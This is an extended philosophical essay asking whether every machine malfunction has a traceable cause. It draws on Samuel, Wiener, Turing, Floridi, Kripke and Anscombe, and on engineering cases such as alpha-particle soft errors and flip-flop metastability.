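# Whether Machine Malfunctions Always Have a Traceable Cause, and Whether That Separates Machines from Humans

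## The argument that only machine errors always have a cause

People who compare machines with humans often distinguish them by their errors. They say an engineer can trace a machine's mistake to an exact fault in its program or parts, whereas a person may just do something unexpected, with no fault to find. Many who hold this view think it marks a difference in kind between mechanisms and agents. An agent, in this sense, is something whose own aims, beliefs and choices properly explain what it does.

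Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist who wrote one of the first programs that improved with practice, stated this view briefly in the journal *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, and it has no will. His central claim, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, was that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except in an infrequent case of malfunctioning. He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer also supplied. Samuel was arguing against Wiener. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* restores the words "Wiener to the contrary" to his sentence.

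### Wiener, Samuel and Lovelace

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who named the field of cybernetics, rejected the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

Wiener's main evidence was checkers programs of the kind Samuel himself had built at IBM. The simplest game-playing program scores each legal move with fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then plays the move with the highest total. Human opponents find such play rigid. A learning program periodically stops playing and uses the record of earlier games to work out which weights would have best fitted the games won as opposed to those lost. It then plays on with the new weights, which nobody typed in. Wiener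 reported that after 10 to 20 hours, a checkers program could clearly outplay its programmer, with tactics that might be quite unforeseen. He called this originality. Mendon-Plasek's *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* finds that early researchers in pattern recognition also credited machine learning with a capacity for "originality", and often justified it on those grounds.

Wiener also conceded that, in principle, people may well be able to eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But he worried that this might take years or generations, and that the machine would have finished its work long before. His worry did not depend on anything breaking. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output ruins its owner, who learns of the large stock of unsaleable bottles six months after he should have stopped production.

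*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), published in *Fortune*, reported that Samuel's checkers program now beat him consistently, but Samuel did not change his view. He attributed this to the program's memory, accuracy and speed. He said it used no technique that a person could not know, and did in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He expected programs to modify their own rules, and even the way they modified them, but only after somebody had shown them how. He allowed an apparent exception, that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, but guessed this was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

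Samuel still held this view two decades later. Samuel (1981), commenting on an older Wiener paper for the mathematician P. R. Masani, endorsed Wiener's 1952 statement that the dangers of the machine are those of human stupidities and shortcomings in material form, not those of an independent will. So the earlier Wiener had agreed with Samuel, at least on the question of will.

The saying is older than either man. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Her remark appeared in the notes to her translation of an Italian account of the Engine. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described the Engine as a purely mechanical computer, using wheels and cards, that Babbage designed but never completed. He answered Lovelace, in part, by saying that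 machines often surprised him.

Lovelace's remark concerns where results come from and doesn't address breakdowns. Samuel treats malfunction as an exception, the one case in which a machine produces something nobody put in. He knew such cases at first hand. The memory of IBM's 701, the machine on which he completed his first checkers program, stored data as charged spots on cathode ray tubes, and according to IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, his improvements raised its mean time to failure to only half an hour. According to the everyday argument, even the results of a malfunction have a traceable source, because a wrong result that did not come from the program came from a faulty part, and someone can find out which part.

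### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Every machine error has a cause in the machine's program or its hardware.
2. Investigators can find that cause exactly.
3. Some human behaviour has no such cause.
4. A thing whose every error has such a cause differs in kind from a thing that sometimes acts without one, and only a thing that sometimes acts without one is an agent.

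From these it follows that machines are not agents. That humans are agents is something the people who make the argument take for granted.

The premises don't match, because those about machines concern *errors* while the one about humans concerns *behaviour*, much of which is not erroneous. The argument therefore also needs to cover a machine's correct outputs. Samuel's principle covers them by holding that the programmer put in any correct result that comes out. With this principle, everything a machine does can be traced either to its program and what people fed into it or to a fault in its parts.

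Ordinary usage supports Premise 4. The philosophical article *Can Machines Think?* quotes an Oxford English Dictionary definition that contrasts a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". The same entry extends the word to a person who acts merely from habit or in obedience to a rule, so it classes some human conduct as machine-like. Philosophers have offered stricter definitions, such as J. R. Lucas's of 1961, which limits the word to things that people can understand as a whole from how their parts work.

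Samuel ended his passage by arguing that anyone who denies the difference must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He seems to reason that if humans and machines do not differ, then either machines have wills that no programmer supplied, which would be magic, or humans have no wills.

Samuel's contemporaries Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of artificial intelligence at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, were not frightened by the talk of mechanism. In Burck's account, they argued that man is no more or less determinate than the computer. They believed that genes program a person at birth and that the rest depends on how the person absorbs and uses what life brings. But Simon did not call the will an illusion. He described the "free behavior" of an intelligent human as the product of "a complex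 but finite and determinate set of laws". Samuel's second option combines a claim about the will with a claim about mechanism, so it excludes the position of someone who accepts the claim about mechanism but rejects the one about the will. Philosophers have long disputed whether that position is coherent.

### Program, input, state and deterministic

Premise 1 mentions a program, which Turing explained by comparison with a human clerk. The word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations by following a book of fixed rules, with no authority to depart from them. A *program* is that book of rules in a form that a machine can store and carry out. A typical instruction tells the machine to add the number in one storage position to the number in another. Other instructions are conditional. For example, the machine may jump to a different instruction if a certain position contains 0, and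 otherwise continue to the next one.

*Input* is whatever reaches the machine from outside, such as a coin or a keystroke. The machine's *state* is everything inside it at a given moment that can affect what it does next, including the contents of its memory.

Turing's example of how these fit together is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second. A lever can hold it still, and a lamp lights in one of its three positions. The position is the state, the lever is the input, and a small table gives the wheel's whole behaviour:

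| Lever | Wheel at position 1 | Wheel at position 2 | Wheel at position 3 (lamp on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | moves to 2 | moves to 3 | moves to 1 |
| Holding | stays at 1 | stays at 2 | stays at 3 |

Each box in the table has exactly one entry, so the machine is *deterministic*, meaning that its present state and input allow only one next state. A computer with an instruction to throw a die and store the result is not deterministic. Turing added that an observer cannot normally tell the two apart by watching, because a deterministic machine that bases its choices on the digits of pi will look just as random.

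Real computers have far more states than the wheel. The Manchester machine of Turing's day had about 2 to the power 165,000 possible states, so nobody could write out its table, although the principle is the same. Turing himself noted that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, because everything really moves continuously and the clean click from one state to the next is a convenient fiction. A computer is deterministic only as long as its hardware follows the table, and a hardware fault is a case where it does not.

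### Five properties that the argument runs together

The phrase "has a cause" can mean at least five different things, which the example of a vending machine can distinguish. A customer pays, presses button 4 for water, and gets a can of cola. The machine's program includes a list that matches buttons to columns of cans. Its inputs are coins and button presses, and its state includes the credit paid so far and the stored list.

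Suppose the person who restocked the vending machine put cola in the water column. Without that mistake the customer would have got water, so the wrong drink *has a cause*. The mistake is only a contributing cause, because the customer also had to press the button and the machine had to lack a sensor that checks what is in the can.

*Having a sufficient cause* is a much stronger property. A sufficient cause is a set of earlier conditions that, given the laws of nature, leaves no other outcome possible. The restocker's slip was not a sufficient cause, because a power cut would have left the customer with no drink at all. The slip together with the button press, the current, a working motor, a clear chute and the absence of any other interference might be sufficient. But an event might have a cause without having a sufficient cause. For example, a worn contact under button 4 might send the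 signal for button 6 about once in fifty presses, with nothing in the earlier state of the world settling which press it will be. The wear would help cause the wrong drink, but nothing would make the error happen on that press rather than the next. Whether any real contact behaves like this is a question for physics, but the distinction requires only that the example make sense.

A machine error can have a cause without *having a cause that someone can find*. Say an electrical spike changes one stored digit in the machine's memory (a bit flip), so that button 4 now points to the cola in column 6. The customer complains, the caretaker switches the machine off and on again, and the correct list reloads from permanent storage. The spike was as real a cause as the restocker's slip, but no trace of it remains, and the engineer who arrives the next morning finds nothing wrong.

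A wrong drink can also *follow from the program*, as it does when the programmer has typed a 6 where the list should have a 4. Every part works, and anyone given the program, the state and the inputs could derive the result by going through the instructions. Burck had this property in mind when he wrote that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of the data and program people feed into it. The cola after the electrical spike does not follow from the program, which called for water. In the case of the misloaded column, the turning of column 4 follows from the program, but the presence of cola in it does not, because no instruction covers what the restocker does.

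Last, a behaviour is *predictable* if someone could work it out before it happens. This always depends on who that person is, what they know and how long they have. A programmer who rereads the list with the typing error can foresee the cola, but the customer cannot. If the machine had a "surprise me" button that picked a column by a fixed calculation from the number of milliseconds since the power came on, the program and the clock would determine the choice, but no customer could name the drink in advance. People can also predict behaviour they cannot explain. A caretaker who has noticed that button 4 gives cola every Monday can predict next Monday's wrong drink without any idea why it happens.

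Once the five are distinguished, the 1960 dispute between Samuel and Wiener looks less like a flat contradiction, because they could both be right about the same game of checkers. Samuel argued that what a machine does follows from its program, and the weights in a checkers program that has taught itself do follow from its instructions and the games it has played. Wiener was mostly concerned with prediction, and with whether anyone could find the explanation in time to act on it.

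The everyday argument is more vulnerable to this confusion because it depends so heavily on the words "no such cause" in premise 3. If a man who has ordered tea every morning for years asks for coffee today, someone who says there was no cause for it may mean that nothing prompted him, that something prompted him but left tea possible, that something settled his choice but nobody will ever discover what, that he was not following instructions, or only that the waiter did not expect it. The waiter's surprise shows that the waiter did not predict the order, but not that nothing caused it. The argument must refer to the same property throughout. If machine errors have sufficient causes, and human behaviour lacks only causes that anyone can find, the premises have not yet established a difference in kind between the man and the vending machine.

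## What counts as a malfunction

Premise 1 is that every machine error has a cause in the program or the hardware. To test it, we have to identify the errors, and a physical description of the machine is not enough for that. Suppose a customer presses button 4, labeled "water", and the vending machine drops a can of cola. A physicist records everything that happens, including the current, the turning motor and the falling can. Cola is the wrong drink because the owner meant button 4 to give water, which is not in the physicist's record. If he had meant it to give cola, the machine would be working and the label would be wrong.

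*Technical Functions as Dispositions* uses a steering wheel to illustrate the two kinds of description. A mechanic knows that the object is round and made of steel, and also knows what it does in a car. "Malfunction" is the second kind of description, one about function. It requires a *specification*, a statement of what the machine or program is supposed to do, or at least an intention that somebody could have written down.

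### Turing's two kinds of error

Turing distinguished two kinds of error in reply to the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. One is the *error of functioning*, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers like to ignore these errors, he wrote, and so they discuss "abstract machines", mathematical fictions that by definition cannot break down. The claim that machines never make mistakes is true only of these abstract machines.

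An *error of conclusion* is a false output. It can arise only when people attach a meaning to the machine's signals, and a machine in perfect working order can produce one. Turing's first example is a machine that only types "0 = 1". His more serious example is a machine that uses scientific induction to generalise from the cases it has been given to new ones. He said this method must be expected to give wrong results occasionally. Elsewhere in the paper, he mentions English children who conclude from the people they have met that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

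Imagine a program of this kind that sorts a company's post. After 10,000 letters in English it concludes that the next will be in English too, and the next is in French. No part has failed, and the machine has carried out every instruction. It is hard to blame the instructions either, because any method that goes beyond its evidence can go wrong. A defender of premise 1 may say that the conclusion still has a cause in the program, and it does. But the same instructions also produced the 10,000 correct conclusions, so they cannot by themselves explain what went wrong this time. (The same difficulty arises with the wrong outputs of trained models.)

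### Dysfunction and misfunction

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) divides malfunctions by how they affect the user. A thing *dysfunctions* when it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of things of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the car but sometimes doesn't, and a cracked wiper leaves streaks. A thing *misfunctions* when it does its job but also has a harmful side effect that it need not have. One of the paper's examples is a film camera that took good pictures but could get hot enough to burn the user.

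Both definitions depend on a comparison. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other guns of its type miss just as often. Side effects are judged by whether the product could have avoided them. A squealing car misfunctions, since cars can run without squealing. Floridi and colleagues did not count exhaust fumes as a misfunction, because petrol cars cannot run without them and drivers had no comparable alternative. But they thought people might come to see the fumes as a misfunction as cleaner vehicles became available at similar cost. A model of car could therefore go from working properly to misfunctioning even though the car itself had not changed.

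### Errors at five levels of one program

Their main example for software is a short program that computes factorials. The factorial of a positive whole number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so the factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120. The factorial of 0 is 1 by convention, so the program returns 1 if its input is 0. Otherwise it runs itself on the number below and multiplies the result by its input. Given 5, it runs itself on 4, then on 3, and so on down to 0, where it returns 1 and the multiplication can start.

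The making of this program has five levels, from what somebody wants to the machine that runs it, and each can have an error of its own:

| Level | In the factorial program | An error at this level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Obtain the factorial of an integer | Nobody excludes negative integers, which have no factorial | Given −1, the program tries −2, then −3, never reaches 0 and usually crashes |
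| Function definition | Integers to integers | The designer admits fractions | Given 2.5, it tries 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and misses 0 |
| Algorithm | Return 1 for 0; otherwise multiply the input by the factorial of the number below | The designer adds where he should multiply | 5 gives 16 |
| Programming | Commands in the language C | The programmer reserves too little space for the answer | 8 typically gives −25,216 instead of 40,320 |
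| Physical implementation | Hardware with enough memory | A bit flip changes the stored answer | 5 gives 56 |

The first error appears in the published example, which specifies only "an integer". The fourth occurs on machines whose largest basic integer is 32,767, where a larger result usually wraps round to a negative number. In the fifth, the computer stores 120 in binary as 1111000 and loses the leading 1, which leaves 56.

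Only the bit flip can affect one copy of the program without affecting the others. Floridi and colleagues therefore conclude that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction. All copies compute the same thing, so none is less reliable than the rest unless its hardware fails. If a programmer meant to write code that multiplies two numbers but wrote code that adds them, Floridi and colleagues would judge each copy against addition, which it performs perfectly. They would attribute the error to the programmer and would not count it as a malfunction of the copy.

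They also deny that a single copy of a program can misfunction. In 2008 a patch for the online game EVE Online included a file called boot.ini, which was also the name of a file the operating system needed to start up, and several thousand computers would not start. No normal copy of the patch existed for comparison, so they attribute the error to the design. They accept that a program as a whole can misfunction in a loose sense, if a possible program could do the same job without the side effect. For example, a word processor might restart whenever someone switches from English to a right-to-left script, while a rival product handles the switch. But they attribute even this to an error in the design or the specification.

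Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails* reaches a similar position from safety engineering. It defines a failure as an event in which a working part stops working, as when a fan blade snaps off, whereas a design error is there from the first day. The essay examines ten well-known cases and concludes that the software failed in none of them. One is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up in 1999 because one module gave impulse in pound-seconds and the rest of the spacecraft read the figures as newton-seconds. But the ten cases are not really evidence, because the definition treats whatever code does as a result of its design and so allows no counterexample. The distinction is still useful to engineers, since a backup computer protects against a broken part but not against an error that both computers share.

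### Objections to the claim that copies cannot malfunction

The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that members of any functional category can be defective. A brake that cannot stop the car, for example, is still a brake. Floridi and colleagues accept that software has functions and conclude that Millikan is mistaken, but one could equally keep her principle and reject their thesis. Suppose a scratch on a disc alters one instruction, so that the copy on that disc gives wrong answers while other copies do not. Floridi and colleagues would blame the disc, although they concede that such cases are debatable. Yet they also say that a copy exists as a physical file, and a damaged file looks like a defective copy. To avoid this conclusion, they have to treat the copy as an abstract text that cannot be physically damaged, and then it cannot malfunction for the same reason that Turing's abstract machines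 cannot.

The program that adds instead of multiplying may also count as malfunctioning or not depending on whether we take its type to be "programs with this code" or "programs for multiplying". Floridi and colleagues say that if no camera of a certain model could take pictures, the model would be badly designed, though one might also call it dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. By the same reasoning, the adding program is a defective multiplication program.

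Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation leads to a different objection. He defines a digital computer as a mechanism whose function is to transform strings of digits according to a rule. A mechanism can fail to perform its function, so a computer can *miscompute*. Piccinini lists five standards for judging this: the designer's intentions, the blueprint, what the manufacturer built, the correct program, and correct use. The adding program miscomputes by the first standard, even though every copy behaves the same way.

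*Mechanistic miscomputation* (Dewhurst, 2014) accepts the mechanistic account but argues that a programmer's mistake cannot make a physically sound computer miscompute. *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst, 2020) extends that claim to hardware faults. Dewhurst's example is a logic gate, a small circuit that combines two signals into one. An AND gate gives a high output only when both inputs are high, while an OR gate needs just one. Say a high input is 5 volts and the gate responds when the two inputs add up to more than 7. If wear lowers that threshold to 4, one high input is enough, and the AND gate has become an OR gate. Dewhurst agrees that the component has malfunctioned, but he says it computes correctly because it follows the rule its structure now embodies. He recognizes hardware problems and programming errors, but no separate class of computational errors.

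Although this seems to support premise 1, which offers the same two options, a gate's outputs can't break its rule if that rule is set only by its present structure. Calling the worn gate a problem requires appealing again to what its makers wanted. Dewhurst partly grants this, accepting that what people usually call miscomputation is a mismatch between what a mechanism is supposed to do and what it does, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Chris Tucker.

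### Babbage's engine

In *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837), Babbage described a machine that would mislead anyone who tried to find its errors by watching it. An observer watches a calculating engine whose wheel shows 1, 2, 3 and so on. In The Victorian Web's text of the passage, the numbers run in unbroken order up to 100,000,001, then jump to 100,010,002, 100,030,003 and 100,060,004. At ten turns a minute, the rate Babbage assumed, the observer would have watched plain counting for about 19 years before the jump, and would probably conclude that something had slipped.

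The engine had not malfunctioned. Babbage had set it from the start to change its rule at that point, so the new numbers followed from its setting as strictly as the first hundred million had. They exceed plain counting by 10,000, then 30,000, then 60,000, which are 10,000 times the sums 1, 1 + 2 and 1 + 2 + 3. After 2,761 terms, another rule replaces this one. In an appendix, which The Victorian Web also reproduces, Babbage wrote that a more powerful engine he was designing could switch from one function to another at any point fixed beforehand, or when certain events occurred. His purpose was theological, to show that apparent breaks in the laws of nature might follow from one wider law laid down at the creation.

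Babbage compared this engine with another that shows the same numbers only because its maker adjusts it by hand before each change. One can add a third engine, built to count by ones forever, in which a worn tooth happens to produce 100,010,002. All three machines show the same number, but it is an error of functioning only in the worn one. An engineer who opened the case could find the worn tooth, but to call the number an error, the engineer would also have to know that the maker had not cut the tooth that way on purpose.

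### Kripke on machines that add

Wittgenstein remarked that people talk as if a machine's future movements were already present in it, and forget that its parts may bend, break or melt. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke went further and asked what makes it true that a person or a machine is adding at all. He invented a function called "quus". Sider defines it in *Kripke on Wittgenstein* as giving the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. For example, 68 quus 57 is 5, while 68 plus 57 is 125.

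Suppose nobody has ever entered a number as large as 57 into a certain calculator. All its answers so far fit both addition and quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Now someone enters 68 and 57, and it shows 5. *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) explains that saying the calculator has broken assumes it was running a program for addition, which is the point at issue. If it was running a program for quus, 5 is the right answer. People can't tell from its behaviour which program it runs unless they already know which outputs are faults.

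An engineer could reasonably look for the answer in the circuits, since a circuit built for quus would presumably include some comparison with 57. But real circuits often behave oddly at certain numbers. On the machine that gave −25,216 for the factorial of 8, adding 1 to 32,767 gives −32,768. This could be called a failure to add or a success at wrap-around addition. Engineers call it a success because the chip's documentation specifies this behavior. They could not have settled the question by examining the circuit alone.

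In practice people settle such cases by asking what the designer wanted. That works, but it makes the standard depend on a person, and Kripke's doubt applies to people too. In the passage Sider quotes, Kripke points out that he never gave himself an instruction about 68 + 57, only a finite number of past examples. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) concludes more generally that no physical thing can objectively follow a logical or mathematical rule by virtue of its physical properties alone. This would separate people from calculators only if people are more than physical things, and the calculator case does not show that they are.

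Kripke presented his book's argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*), but the point about machines does not depend on his reading of Wittgenstein. Kripke also gave a talk criticising functionalism, roughly the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, and Burgess (2016) finds only a few brief references to Wittgenstein in it. The point about machines also allows for calculators to break. Once people agree on a specification, whether an output departs from it is an ordinary matter of fact.

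### What this does to premise 1

Someone who defends premise 1 can answer that every machine error still falls under either the program or the hardware. That is true partly because people call an error a design error when the hardware turns out to be sound, whatever else contributed to it.

People could agree on what happened inside a computer and still disagree about what went wrong, as the millennium bug illustrates. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so the day after 31 December 1999 could come out as 1 January 1900. *Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017) includes an invented classroom debate in which one pupil says that the specification was probably right and the programmers encoded the dates carelessly. Another says the specification was incomplete, and a third says the world around the software had changed. The pupils also argue about a 2016 episode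 in which Google Translate rendered "Russia" as "Mordor", and one suggests that whether this was a design mistake depends on what Google changed to fix it.

Turing's inductive machine fits the two categories least well. The letter-sorting program reached a false conclusion, but no one will find a faulty instruction in it. If its specification requires the conclusion that the evidence best supports, the program met the specification and did not malfunction. If the specification requires every conclusion to be true, no method of induction could meet it, and the fault lies with whoever wrote it.

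Human errors can be sorted this way too. Entropic Thoughts says that human decision-making never fails either, because decisions depend on training and environment, so a human error is a sign that a system needs to be redesigned. The essay offers this as a practical rule for engineers, not as philosophy. Still, if a scheme can also classify every human error, its ability to classify every machine error is not evidence that machines differ from humans.

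Many machine errors have a definite fault behind them. The factorial program that gives 16 has a plus sign where it needs a multiplication sign, and anyone who reads the code can find it. But a person put the plus sign there, perhaps through tiredness or a misread note, or perhaps for no reason anyone could name. If that slip had the kind of cause premise 1 requires, it is not an example of the uncaused human behaviour in premise 3. If it had none, the machine's error, like the programmer's, traces back to an event without such a cause.

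## What it is for a malfunction to have a cause

When a machine's output breaks its specification, the error does not always have a single cause, or one that made it inevitable. Many serious accidents have several causes, none of which would have done the harm alone. Some memory errors begin with an event that, according to standard physics, nothing earlier made inevitable. The everyday argument assumes that the cause is one exact fault that an engineer could point to, and that this fault made the error inevitable.

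### Causes that do not necessitate their effects

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe attacked the first assumption in "Causality and Determination", her 1971 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, which appears in Sosa and Tooley's anthology *Causation* (1993). She argued that philosophers from Aristotle onwards had treated causing as a kind of necessitating, and so had assumed that if a set-up produces an effect on one occasion and not on another, the two occasions must differ in some other way. Anscombe thought this was often a good rule for research, but saw no reason to believe that it is always true.

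Anscombe gives the example of a contagious disease. If a patient had exactly one contact with someone who has the disease, and then caught it, people suppose that it came from that contact. But a doctor asked just after the contact could probably have said only that the patient might catch it. We can therefore know the cause of an illness without knowing of any condition that guarantees it. In Anscombe's view, all causes have in common that their effects come from them, as a child comes from its parents, and whether an effect had to happen is a separate question.

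Anscombe wrote that "not being determined does not imply not being caused". She used an example from the physicist Richard Feynman to answer the objection that the doctor is merely ignorant, and that a complete list of conditions would show that the illness was inevitable. Someone connects a bomb to a Geiger counter near some radioactive material, so that the bomb will explode if the counter reaches a certain reading, which it may or may not do. If the bomb goes off, nobody will doubt what caused the explosion, although nothing settled beforehand that it would happen.

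The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the pair, even if nobody knows what it is. Anscombe complained that he gave no reason for believing this. The bomb is a hard case for his view because the standard physics of radioactive decay gives only probabilities. Her own account is weak as a definition of causation, since "comes from" is hardly clearer than "is caused by". But she didn't need a definition to show that people recognise causes without first establishing that those causes necessitate their effects.

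### From a decaying atom to a flipped bit

Computer memory contains an accidental version of Feynman's bomb. In the late 1970s, random errors appeared in an Intel memory chip that held about 4,000 bits. According to IEEE's *Alpha-particle Effects*, Timothy May and Murray Woods of Intel showed in 1978 that the errors came from traces of uranium and thorium in the ceramic packaging. May and Woods (1979) set out the physical model in *Soft Errors in Dynamic Memories*.

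The malfunction starts with an unstable atom in the lid above the chip. When a uranium-238 atom decays, it emits an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons, with an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts (MeV). Some atoms further along the uranium and thorium decay chains emit alpha particles with up to twice that energy.

If the particle reaches the chip, it knocks electrons loose as it travels through the silicon, stopping after only 20 to 50 thousandths of a millimetre. Rauch's *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits* gives the charge freed as about 44 femtocoulombs, or 275,000 electrons, for every MeV the particle loses. A 5 MeV particle therefore frees about 1.4 million electrons. Beta and gamma rays also free electrons, but they spread them over millimetres or centimetres, so too few land near any one memory cell to cause an error.

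Each cell in the chip stored its bit as the presence or absence of electrons in a small region of silicon called a well. The electric field around an empty well drew in some of the loose electrons. The *critical charge* is the smallest amount of charge that changes the stored value. In *Alpha Particles and One Time Pads*, a 1992 mailing-list post, a former Intel physicist who said he had discovered the effect recalled that by 1976 fewer than half a million electrons separated a 1 from a 0. A single particle could therefore fill an empty well and flip the bit. Engineers call this a *soft* error because the particle does no lasting damage and the cell stores the next value correctly.

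May and Woods also exposed chips to polonium-210, a strong source of alpha particles, to make the errors more frequent. So there is good evidence that alpha particles cause such errors. Whether a particular flip has a *sufficient* cause depends partly on how far back we look. Less than a billionth of a second before the flip, the particle is already heading for that well and the outcome is nearly settled, but a day earlier it is not. In standard quantum mechanics, a uranium-238 atom has a one in two chance of decaying over the next 4.5 billion years or so, however old it already is. Two such atoms in the same conditions can decay at very different times without any earlier difference between them. The vending machine contact was an invented example in which nothing settled when it would misfire, but on this theory the atoms in the lid do behave that way. Engineers also model them that way.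 Rauch describes an IBM program that estimates error rates by repeatedly picking the place and direction of a decay at random and calculating how much charge reaches the circuit.

Some physicists reject the claim that decay has no sufficient cause. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, particles always have exact positions and a wave guides their motion. The initial positions and the wave determine when an atom will decay, although nobody could learn the positions precisely enough to predict it. Hugh Everett's 1957 interpretation is also deterministic, but in it the atom decays at a given moment in some branches of the universe and not in others, so one engineer finds a flipped bit while a counterpart in another branch does not. Observations of decaying atoms have not settled which of these views is right.

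Someone could therefore save the strong form of premise 1 by adopting Bohm's theory. But this would create a problem for the everyday argument, because the theory also covers the atoms in human bodies. If every machine error has a sufficient cause under Bohm's theory, so does every human movement, unless something outside physics intervenes. Premise 3 requires that some human behaviour lack such a cause.

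Rejecting sufficient causes for decay doesn't help the argument either. The memory chip would then sometimes go wrong without a sufficient cause, which would put it on the human side of premise 4's distinction, though nobody thinks the chip is an agent. Anscombe believed that human freedom requires undetermined physical events, but she added that an event's being undetermined is not enough to make it free. Freedom involves at least the power to act according to an idea. By the same reasoning, random noise in neurons would not by itself make anyone free.

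### Metastability

Another kind of error arises in circuits with no radioactive material near them. A *flip-flop* is a circuit that stores one bit. At each tick of a clock, it samples its input and holds the result, a 0 or a 1, using a loop of two amplifiers that each drive the other towards the opposite voltage. This can fail if the input changes at almost exactly the moment of sampling, which can easily happen when the signal comes from a device with a different clock. Both sides of the loop may then start near the halfway voltage, and the circuit is *metastable*, like a ball balanced on top of a hill. A metastable flip-flop is in neither state, which illustrates Turing's point that the clean click from one state to the next is a convenient fiction.

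The balance doesn't last. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, shows that the voltage difference between the two sides grows exponentially, so a smaller initial difference takes longer to become a clear 0 or 1. The initial difference depends on exactly when the clock cut off the input and on noise, the small random voltages caused by heat. Ginosar is wary of the common claim that the circuit gets stuck in the middle and then escapes at random, because the timing matters too. But when the difference is very small, the much larger noise can determine which way the circuit settles.

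A designer deals with this by waiting before using the result. If the circuit still hasn't settled when the wait ends, the system may fail. The mean time between failures is

MTBF = exp(t/τ) / (T · fc · fd)

where t is the waiting time and τ (tau) is the time in which the voltage difference grows by a factor of about 2.718. T is the width of the window around each clock tick in which a changing input can make the circuit metastable. The clock ticks fc times a second, and the input changes fd times a second.

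The chance that any one change of the input falls in a window is T · fc, so the circuit becomes metastable T · fc · fd times a second. The probability that it is still unsettled after time t is exp(−t/τ). Multiplying that rate by this probability gives the number of failures per second, and dividing 1 by the result gives the formula for the MTBF.

Suppose τ and T are both 0.1 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the clock runs at 100 MHz and the input changes 10 million times a second. The circuit then becomes metastable 100,000 times a second. If the designer waits 2 nanoseconds, on average one in exp(20), or about 485 million, of these events causes a failure, which means one failure every 4,850 seconds, or about 81 minutes. Waiting another nanosecond multiplies the average time between failures by exp(10), or about 22,000, to about 3.4 years. In one of Ginosar's examples, with a faster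 circuit, the average is 4 × 10²⁹ years. No finite wait reduces the risk to zero, and Electronic Design's *Clock Domain Crossing and Synchronizers (Part 1)* (2026) still describes metastability as unavoidable when signals pass between parts of a chip with different clocks.

The formula gives only an average rate, so someone who knows that failures come every 81 minutes on average can't say whether the next one will come in ten seconds or three hours. Predicting that would require knowing the starting voltages extremely precisely. If the circuit settles at a difference of about 0.1 volts, as in Ginosar's simulation, a failure after 2 nanoseconds requires a starting difference below about 0.2 billionths of a volt. Ginosar puts thermal noise at a millionth of a volt or more, which is thousands of times larger.

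Metastability is weaker evidence against sufficient causes than radioactive decay is. In classical physics, the motions of countless electrons would be a sufficient cause of the noise, even if tracking them were hopeless. But metastability does mean that not every output can be derived from the program, the inputs as 0s and 1s, and the stored state, because the outcome can also depend on exactly when a voltage changed and on the noise at that instant.

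Ginosar begins with a spacecraft that ran without a glitch through a year of tests until its power supply burned out. Its designers had passed the same incoming signal through two *synchronizers*, circuits that give a metastable flip-flop time to settle. One settled at 1 and the other at 0, which switched on too many units at once and overloaded the power supply. An engineer eventually identified the synchronizer failure as the cause, but one could also name the unlucky timing of the signal, the decision to use two synchronizers, or the lack of any safeguard against switching on so many units together.

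### Which condition is "the" cause

Under a common counterfactual test, something is a cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it. This test can include too much. All the candidates in the spacecraft's case pass, but so does the decision to build the spacecraft. It can also exclude too much. If two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same moment, either one alone would have killed him, so neither passes the test.

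The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie gave a more exact account in a 1965 essay, also in Sosa and Tooley, that uses that example. Suppose experts conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. Together these conditions were sufficient, but the others would not have been sufficient without the short-circuit. Mackie called the short-circuit an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

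In symbols, a fire occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y, where A is the short-circuit, X is everything else that must accompany it, and Y is all the other ways a fire could start. Someone can know that A was a cause without being able to list X and Y in full. Mackie admitted that his analysis didn't fit the case of the two bullets, but pointed out that people also hesitate to say of either bullet that it caused the death.

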